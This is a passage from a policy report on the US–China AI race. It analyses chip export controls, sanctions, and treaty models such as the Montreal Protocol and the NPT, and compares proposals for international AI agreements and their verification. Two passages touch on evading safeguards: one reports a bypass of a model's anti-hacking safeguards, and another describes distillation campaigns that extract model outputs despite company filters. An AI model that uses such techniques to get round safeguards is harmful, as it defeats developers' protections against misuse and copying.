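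Buyers that are not racing themselves are better placed to use exclusion, but they would have to act together. Suppose ten countries each account for a tenth of a developer's foreign market, and the developer has no sales at home. With a 70 percent chance of detection, at least nine of the ten have to close their markets. If each is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that enough of them act is 74 percent. If each is 80 percent likely, the chance falls to 38 percent. A defector could lower these chances by offering one or two countries a discount.

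A joint ban would need a common test of which models it covered, because countries' existing laws define general-purpose AI differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions it studied, including the European Union and South Korea, address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the type of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore fall under the rules in one country but not in another.

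How much a country loses by excluding a developer depends on what else it can buy. The leading American developers are closely matched, so if a country barred one careless company, its businesses could switch to a competitor and lose little. Barring all American developers at once would leave the country with weaker models for its industry, scientists and defence against cyberattacks. Exclusion by outside buyers is therefore a more believable threat against a single company than against a whole country that refuses to slow down.

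## Denying chips and models to rivals

A state that funds AI development through taxes doesn't need foreign customers, but it still needs chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The US government can therefore withhold chips from a rival, and can also order American developers to withhold their models. Whether this gives the rival a reason to stop racing depends on the conditions for restoring access.

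### Denial with and without a way out

Denial can be conditional, ending when the target cooperates, or unconditional, continuing whatever the target does. Suppose that in the running example without a risk of disaster, losing access to American chips lowers a state's payoff by 2.5. The table shows that state's payoffs.

| The state's choice | No denial | Denial only if it races | Denial whatever it does |
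|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint, while its rival holds back | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Racing, while its rival holds back | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Restraint, while its rival races | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Racing, while its rival races | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Conditional denial makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Unconditional denial lowers the state's payoff by the same amount whether or not it races, so racing is still better by 2 if the rival holds back and by 1 if the rival races.

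Real chip controls are less clear-cut. A state that races needs more chips than one that holds back, so even unconditional denial hurts a racer more. But if its rival holds back, a state will still race unless denial lowers the payoff from racing more than 2 points further than it lowers the payoff from restraint. If denial lowered the payoff from racing by 3 and the payoff from restraint by 1.5, racing alone would still be worth 2, compared with 1.5 for restraint.

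Conditional denial also depends on trust. If the controls are already in force, the target must believe that restraint would end them. When its rival is restrained, the target does better by showing restraint too only if the probability that the denier keeps its word, multiplied by the target's loss from denial, is above 2. The target must therefore be more than 80 percent sure of the denier's word if the loss is 2.5, and more than 50 percent sure if it is 4.

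Unconditional denial can still serve a different purpose by slowing the target and giving the leader more time. Most American chip policy fits that purpose better.

### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tightened these restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024, the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. Its stated aim was to "impair the capability" of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips.

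The Biden administration's last major step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before the administration left office. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that this "diffusion rule" put countries into three tiers. Advanced chips could be exported to the first tier without a licence. Licence applications were likely to be approved for the second tier and refused for the third, which included China. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

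The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. The department did not issue one in the next year and a half.

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by having officials judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to certify that sales would not delay American orders, and that China and Macau would receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers. An independent American laboratory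 had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen remote users. None of these conditions concerned how fast or how safely the buyer developed AI.

### Licences and deliveries

Approvals far exceeded shipments. Records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, count 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. In July, the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

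Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of chips from the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them. According to The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is uncertain, and most of those chips cannot be part of the reported sales, because $2.4 billion would then come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price.

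Beijing was holding the chips back because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. By late 2026, both governments were limiting H200 shipments to China.

### Renting what one cannot buy

After the first controls, demand for American AI chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where operators built data centres and rented the chips to Chinese customers over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this apparent loophole to the 2023 rule, which barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that the ban covered rented computing power all along, which surprised many companies.

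The promised replacement for the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 chips of a similar generation. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places, though it would struggle to train one large model that way.

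A foreign operator with chips already in place will also need permission if it later starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

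In officially explaining these rules, American officials have not named anything China could do to end the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January that it wanted to maintain American technological superiority and ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. In November, it said the new restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The denial is unconditional for China, but the November rule is partly conditional for third countries, because the Commerce Department threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse status under American export controls.

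The United States has also used conditional denial to bargain with China over export controls. In September 2025, it extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. That November, it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The two governments can evidently trade one restriction for another, but this deal did not include restraint in AI.

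### Withholding the models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

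The order looks more like a safety recall than an attempt to hold back a competitor. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Gold in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026), the company objected that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The order treated allies and rivals alike and made no demands of any foreign government. It was also temporary, since Anthropic was releasing an updated Fable by September.

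The November rule formally removed the diffusion rule's general control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, and no other general control has replaced it. The US government can still issue orders like the one to Anthropic, but developers mostly decide who may use their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic's main concern is distillation, because a rival can learn from a model's answers without having access to its weights. Both companies now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to flag attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

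Both figures come from the companies, and both concern reasoning, which is only part of what a rival can copy. When a model writes software, the customer still sees the files it edits and the commands it runs. A Chinese developer can test that work and train its own model on the successful examples. Chinese distillers have mainly targeted coding. A MiniMax campaign focused on it accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. Chinese resellers also provide access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' questions and the answers as training data. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

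### What denial has done to China's computing power

The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Export controls explain only part of the gap. American companies also have much more money to spend on chips, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports now add to the gap.

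The estimate still gives a rough idea of what the November rule could achieve. By the institute's figures, each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds a little over three months to the American lead. If Chinese developers rent a third of their computing power abroad and lose all of that third, the advantage would grow from 16 to 24 times, adding about two months to the lead before any copying. If they rent half, the gain would be about three months. Both gains are useful but smaller than the six and a half months that the institute thinks Chinese developers regain through distillation.

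Smuggling makes the gap harder to measure because outsiders know little about its scale. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Renting may have reduced the incentive to smuggle while renting seemed legal. If so, the November rule could restore some of that incentive.

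The most recent official American estimate of China's own output was low. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 advanced chips that year. That is fewer than the 272,000 American chips his office had licensed for just four Chinese companies by May 2026. But the estimate is old, and Kessler, who was in charge of the controls, had an interest in showing that they worked.

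Export restrictions also affect Chinese chip production in two opposite ways. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many chips Chinese factories can make, while restrictions on finished chips guarantee those factories customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for selling to China on the grounds that shutting out American chipmakers benefits their Chinese competitors. He profits from such sales, but Beijing's own limits on Nvidia's H200 chips suggest that it also expects Chinese chipmakers to benefit.

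### China's answer with minerals

China can also deny materials to its rivals. In December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, satellites and weapons. The ban was retaliation for American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Its export controls helped make the United States back down in the trade war of 2025.

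Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025, after the two presidents agreed a truce in South Korea. On 24 November 2026, it extended the suspension only until 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Short extensions let Beijing keep threatening to restore the ban. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the new chip rules. The suspended ban is much closer to conditional denial than the American chip controls are, because the United States keeps access to the minerals as long as the truce holds.

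Retaliation makes denial more harmful to the side that starts it. If withholding chips lowers China's payoff by 2.5 and China's response lowers the United States' payoff by 2, Washington has to decide whether slowing China is worth that loss. Retaliating also hurts China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks that new controls on rare earths would destroy the truce, and that Beijing badly needs to stop further American restrictions.

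### The record of economic sanctions

The general record of sanctions is a rough guide to how often denial changes a government's behaviour. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007) examined 204 episodes since 1914. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this test, 34 percent succeeded.

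Sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time when they sought a modest change of policy, 31 percent when they aimed to weaken the target's military, and 30 percent when they sought other major changes in policy. The military aim is closer to the stated purpose of the chip controls. Giving up a race for AI would be a major change for any state that thought a decisive advantage was possible.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition of the data had counted as successes. He concluded that force had settled 18 of them, the target had made no visible concession in eight, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear. That left five successes, a rate of about 4 percent.

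Elliott replied that Pape was applying a different test. He asked whether sanctions could replace force, while she and her colleagues asked whether sanctions had contributed to the result. For an AI agreement, Pape's test matters more if denial alone is supposed to make a superpower hold back, since few would want to back it up with force. Elliott's test is fairer if denial is part of a package that also includes inspections and rewards.

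Imposed sanctions are also a biased sample, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that threats therefore succeed more often than the record of imposed sanctions suggests. This counts against the present chip controls as a tool of persuasion, because Washington has already imposed them and can only offer to lift them or threaten to add more.

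Hufbauer and his co-authors also advised governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt. The United States has instead tightened its controls in stages, in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026, with a partial relaxation in between.

### Using a lead or losing leverage

The best argument for unconditional denial is that it gives the United States time without needing China's cooperation. The US government does not have to trust Chinese promises, because it can count chips instead. If the November rule adds two months to the American lead, American developers could spend two more months on safety and stay as far ahead as they are now. Denial may also reassure Washington in a trust dilemma, because China is less able to race in secret if it is short of chips.

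But the extra time reduces the danger only if someone uses it for safety, and Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would justify slowing down.

Denial can also make the other side less willing to hold back. In the running example with a 20 percent risk of disaster, holding back is a state's better choice only if it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will do the same. If new controls lowered China's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 50 percent to 40 percent, racing would become its better choice. The timing of the November rule made this reaction more likely. Washington announced it days before a summit, and China's Commerce Ministry said it violated understandings between the two presidents, The Straits Times reports. According to Garcia Herrero, officials in Beijing blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the American government.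 If so, they may also doubt that a promise from President Trump to lift the controls would survive opposition from his own officials. A China that has fallen further behind may also race harder, like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model.

Washington could still use chip controls as a bargaining asset by offering to relax them in return for restraint. China turns away some older American chips, but its protest against the November rule suggests that it still places a high value on access to the best ones. That value will shrink as Chinese factories improve. If ending denial is worth 4 to China today, an American promise that China considers 60 percent reliable is enough to make restraint its better response to American restraint. Once domestic chips have halved that value, even a completely reliable promise is not enough.

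## Agreements that combine rewards and exclusion

American chip controls deny China computing power without offering any way to regain it. An agreement can offer a way by combining exclusion with a reward, so that a rival that shows restraint keeps its access and gains something more. The Montreal Protocol and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used this combination, and so do several plans for an international agreement on AI.

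### Why each needs less of the other

In the running example without a risk of disaster, a reward or a penalty used alone must be above 2 to stop a state from racing. A reward of 1.1 combined with a penalty of 1 is also enough, because restraint is then worth 4.1 and racing 4. The rewards for two states total 2.2 instead of more than 4, and the threatened penalty is less than half as large.

A member that cheats can also lose its reward. This threat is easy to believe because withholding the reward saves the provider money, whereas closing a market or stopping chip sales usually hurts the punisher too. But a cheater keeps the reward until it is caught. If the chance of detection is 70 percent, the reward and the penalty must add up to about 2.9, compared with 2 if detection is certain.

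Combining rewards with exclusion also helps members bargain with countries that have not joined. Suppose complying with an agreement would cost a poor country 6. If members offer only money, they must pay it more than 6. If staying out would cost it 4 in lost trade, it will join for any payment above 2. Exclusion alone could work if it cost the country more than 6, but the country would then be much worse off than before the agreement existed, and would have a strong reason to help outsiders undermine it.

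### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The treaty barred members from trading these chemicals with non-members and from importing products that contained them from non-members.

Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply. China and India, where demand for refrigerators was about to grow quickly, still stayed out at first. In 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They planned to spend $160 million in the first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country in the world has since ratified the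 treaty.

Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning that each country has its own reasons to join and comply. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) applies this to the trade ban. Without the ban, factories outside the treaty could have made CFCs and sold them to everyone, so members would have paid for cuts that did little good. A member that stopped trading with outsiders protected both its own industry and the ozone layer. Once enough countries had joined, members were better off enforcing the ban than dropping it, which made the threat credible.

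The threat worked only if enough countries joined. Suppose joining costs a country 4, and losing all its trade in these goods would cost it 10. If members account for 30 percent of that trade, staying out costs only 3, so the country stays out. If they account for two thirds, staying out costs 6.7, so it joins. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being stuck in a small and ineffective group.

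The threat to deny chips to a racing state is credible for a similar reason, since a country that sells them puts itself in more danger. The supply is also concentrated. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. But the seller keeps the profit from each sale while everyone shares the added danger, so every member is tempted to make exceptions.

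In other respects, CFCs were a much easier problem than AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has no safe model of equal capability to offer instead. The US government estimated that the country would benefit from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. A country that kept using CFCs saved money but gained no power over others, so a few hundred million dollars could matter to China and India. That sum would not matter to a state that hoped for a decisive advantage in AI, and ten extra years to comply would give that state time to gain it.

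The treaty's members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as some electronics, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries includes a similar ban on goods designed with uncertified AI.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them. These countries promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

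The exclusion came later. In 1974, India, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of nuclear materials and equipment. In 1992, they agreed to supply reactors and fuel to countries without recognised nuclear arsenals only if those countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities.

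The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared there might be in the 1970s. The treaty's rewards don't fully explain the low number, because West Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American promises of protection, which made weapons of their own less necessary.

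Many countries think the bargain locked in an unequal order. An Indian foreign minister called it "nuclear apartheid", because it let five states keep weapons that everyone else had to give up. More than 50 years later, all five still have them. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries also feel the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear benefits have fallen short. In 2008, the suppliers made an exception that let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty, which suggested that an important enough country could refuse the bargain and still get the reward.

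Like nuclear weapons, AI requires a scarce input that governments can control. O'Keefe compares advanced chips to highly enriched uranium, but acknowledges that chips have many more harmless uses than uranium, so withholding them does more damage. He also points out that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop.

More importantly, an agreement to slow frontier AI development has to restrain the two leaders themselves, whereas the NPT barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and let the superpowers keep their arsenals. An AI agreement may also have to work perfectly. The NPT has survived four failures, but Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war.

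In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that the leader in AI has reasons to hold back that the nuclear powers did not have, which makes agreement easier. In his view, a state could easily lose control of its own AI, whereas nuclear weapons hardly endanger the country that owns them. A president or company head could also use superintelligence to become a dictator, which nobody could do with a nuclear arsenal.

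### Coalitions led by democracies

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. AI would give the coalition military superiority, and the coalition would share the technology's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that its adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing. Scher and colleagues list this strategy among the proposals to race ahead while slowing opponents.

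Two years later, Amodei wanted the coalition's own companies to slow down as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

- AI companies admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
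- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But he wants to gain this time without giving up the American lead, and his outline of the third step offers China no particular reward.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" gives rewards a larger role. Its name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute to the others, which could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them, computing power, technical training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be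 expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help design these benefits from the start, partly because China may offer them technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a country could take shared chips or models and then leave, much as India used the Canadian reactor. The plan also assumes that governments regulate in good faith and that private companies do most frontier development, since a government that built its own frontier models would have to regulate itself.

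The American-led coalition would be open to most states that accepted its rules, but O'Keefe does not settle whether that should include China. He expects the coalition to be much weaker without China if Chinese companies succeed in building an independent chip industry, so postponing an invitation to China is risky.

### Agreements built around both rivals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, have drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead together. Each would have a seat and a veto on its governing council. Other powerful states could gain seats later, and the goal would be for as many countries as possible to join.

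The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Members would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at full speed, a group of that size would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year.

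Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, members could keep using existing models and build specialised systems, for example for medicine or self-driving cars. Non-members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. Members would encourage other countries to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions if that failed. If a state tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt its work.

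*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends "Plan A" but does not predict it. The plan is a slower path to superintelligence rather than an open-ended halt. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened. According to Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and make AI research transparent.

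Each government regulates its own companies. If the deal breaks down, each can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began, for instance through remote switches. The two could also put new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. This penalty would hit both sides, unlike a trade ban, because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own.

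Other countries would join within a year or two. They would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and some of the scenario, calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own.

| Proposal | Members | Reward | Penalty | China's position |
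|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition (2024) | democracies and countries that support them | a share of AI's benefits | loss of chips, military inferiority | an opponent until it accepts the coalition's terms |
| Amodei's three steps (2026) | companies, then democracies, then authoritarian states if possible | for companies, rivals that also slow down | government rules at home, chip controls abroad | a possible partner in the last step |
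| Chips for Peace | the United States, its allies and most states that accept the rules | models, computing power, training or cash | expulsion, loss of chips and models | undecided |
| MIRI's treaty | the United States and China, then as many states as possible | the rival's restraint, security, AI for permitted uses | loss of chips, sanctions, disruption | joint leader with a veto |
| Plan A | the United States and China, then other states important to AI | shared research, access to AI, a share of the wealth | destruction of new computing power | joint leader with less computing power |

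### Whether China would gain by joining

China will compare the benefits of an agreement with what it expects from a race. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to China, losing is worth 0, and China estimates its chance of winning at q. Racing is then worth 10q. If an agreement led by both states is worth 4 to each, China prefers it when q is below 40 percent. If a coalition built to win the race offers China a share of its benefits worth 2, China accepts only when q is below 20 percent.

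Now suppose that a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that lowers China's payoff by 10, no matter who is racing. Racing is then worth 8q − 2 to China. An agreement that stops the race removes this danger, so China prefers it unless q is above 75 percent. A coalition built to win, however, keeps racing after China gives up, so the danger remains and the coalition's offer is worth only −0.4 to China. China still accepts that offer only when q is below 20 percent.

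In this example, fear of disaster gives a rival a strong reason to join an agreement designed to include it, but no reason to give in to a coalition that is trying to win. The rival would have some reason to give in if the coalition would be more careful without a competitor, as the model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests. This problem is also smaller for Amodei's newer plan, because the democracies would slow down themselves.

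A coalition built to win can instead try to reduce its rival's chances. If chip controls lower China's estimate of q, its chance of winning, from 30 to 15 percent, China does better to accept the coalition's offer. But if China thinks the coalition is only 50 percent likely to share its benefits after winning, it accepts only when q is below 10 percent.

China may not think it is losing the AI race. A critique of Plan A, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, but notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Its author doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such intrusive inspections to prevent a defeat it may not expect. Kokotajlo replied that this would weaken his argument that China would want a deal, but give the United States more reason to want one.

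### What Washington would have to accept

By the same calculation, the United States might refuse an equal agreement. If it puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, racing is worth 4.4 to it and the agreement only 4. Suppose China puts its own chance at 40 percent, so that racing is worth 1.2 to it. The two estimates add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one side is too optimistic. A deal is still possible, because the agreement is worth 8 in total and the two states together require just over 5.6. They could agree on 5 for the United States and 3 for China. Without the danger of disaster, they would require 8 and 4, and no division of 8 would satisfy both.

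Plan A includes an unequal division of this kind. The United States would give up its lead in training methods, which Kokotajlo calls "a serious concession to China", but would secure its lead in computing power. He has no firm view on the exact terms and expects the two sides to bargain over them.

MIRI's treaty leaves less room for such bargaining because the same limits apply to both states and the United States gives up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is currently worried enough to sign, but they believe leaders would be willing to act if they understood the danger.

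Some Americans also expect China to take the rewards and ignore the rules. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has done this with trade agreements, using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. China's record under the Montreal Protocol is more mixed. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a CFC banned by the treaty were rising again, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. China's membership hadn't prevented cheating, but outsiders could detect it by measuring the air, and the treaty survived.

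Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. He expects American rules to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. This would let the United States show restraint before negotiations were complete, but it would then have less to offer in return for China's restraint.

### Reasons to stay in

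An agreement that both states want to join can still fail later. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections cannot give either state a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change. Kokotajlo replies that a state loses more by leaving each year, because a breakdown would destroy all the computing power built since the deal began.

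That protection weakens if one economy depends on AI much more than the other. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China might gain from destroying both countries' chips if the United States relied on them more. It also objects that Plan A does not specify how the two governments would settle disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators think this is too dangerous, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents settle the matter by bargaining and threatening each other. Without clearer rules, a government might hesitate to give its rival the power to cripple its economy. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better arrangement, but that even this loose one would be safer than the present race.

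The plans also differ on when restraint should end, which Finke (2026) describes as an unresolved question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits for decades if necessary, until researchers had a long record of solving problems in AI alignment and broadly agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. Alexander thinks a long halt would probably collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work in about a decade, though it allows a longer pause if alignment remains unsolved.

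When a pause ends on a fixed date, the state with more computing power has the advantage in any new race, and under Plan A that would be the United States. As the date approaches, China would therefore have more and more reason to leave early or demand better terms, unless both states had already agreed on how they would develop AI afterwards. Plan A puts the chance of such a deal happening at all at between 5 and 20 percent.

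## Whether defection can be detected and answered in time

Rewards and exclusion work only if the members of an agreement can tell who is complying and can respond before a defector has won. Gan notes that in 1989, American officials considering how to verify the START treaty on nuclear weapons separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement would need all three, and its members might have less than a year to complete them.

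### What inspectors can see

Large AI projects are hard to hide because they need so much equipment. Since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, inspectors could compare its production records with the chips they count in data centres. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power lines. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 need about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use.

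| | What outsiders can observe | What a developer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | factory output, sales, chips counted on site | smuggled or undeclared chips |
| **Data centres** | large buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| **Electricity** | the consumption of large sites | small training runs |
| **Models** | anything a developer has released | models it uses only internally |
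| **Research** | published papers | new algorithms |

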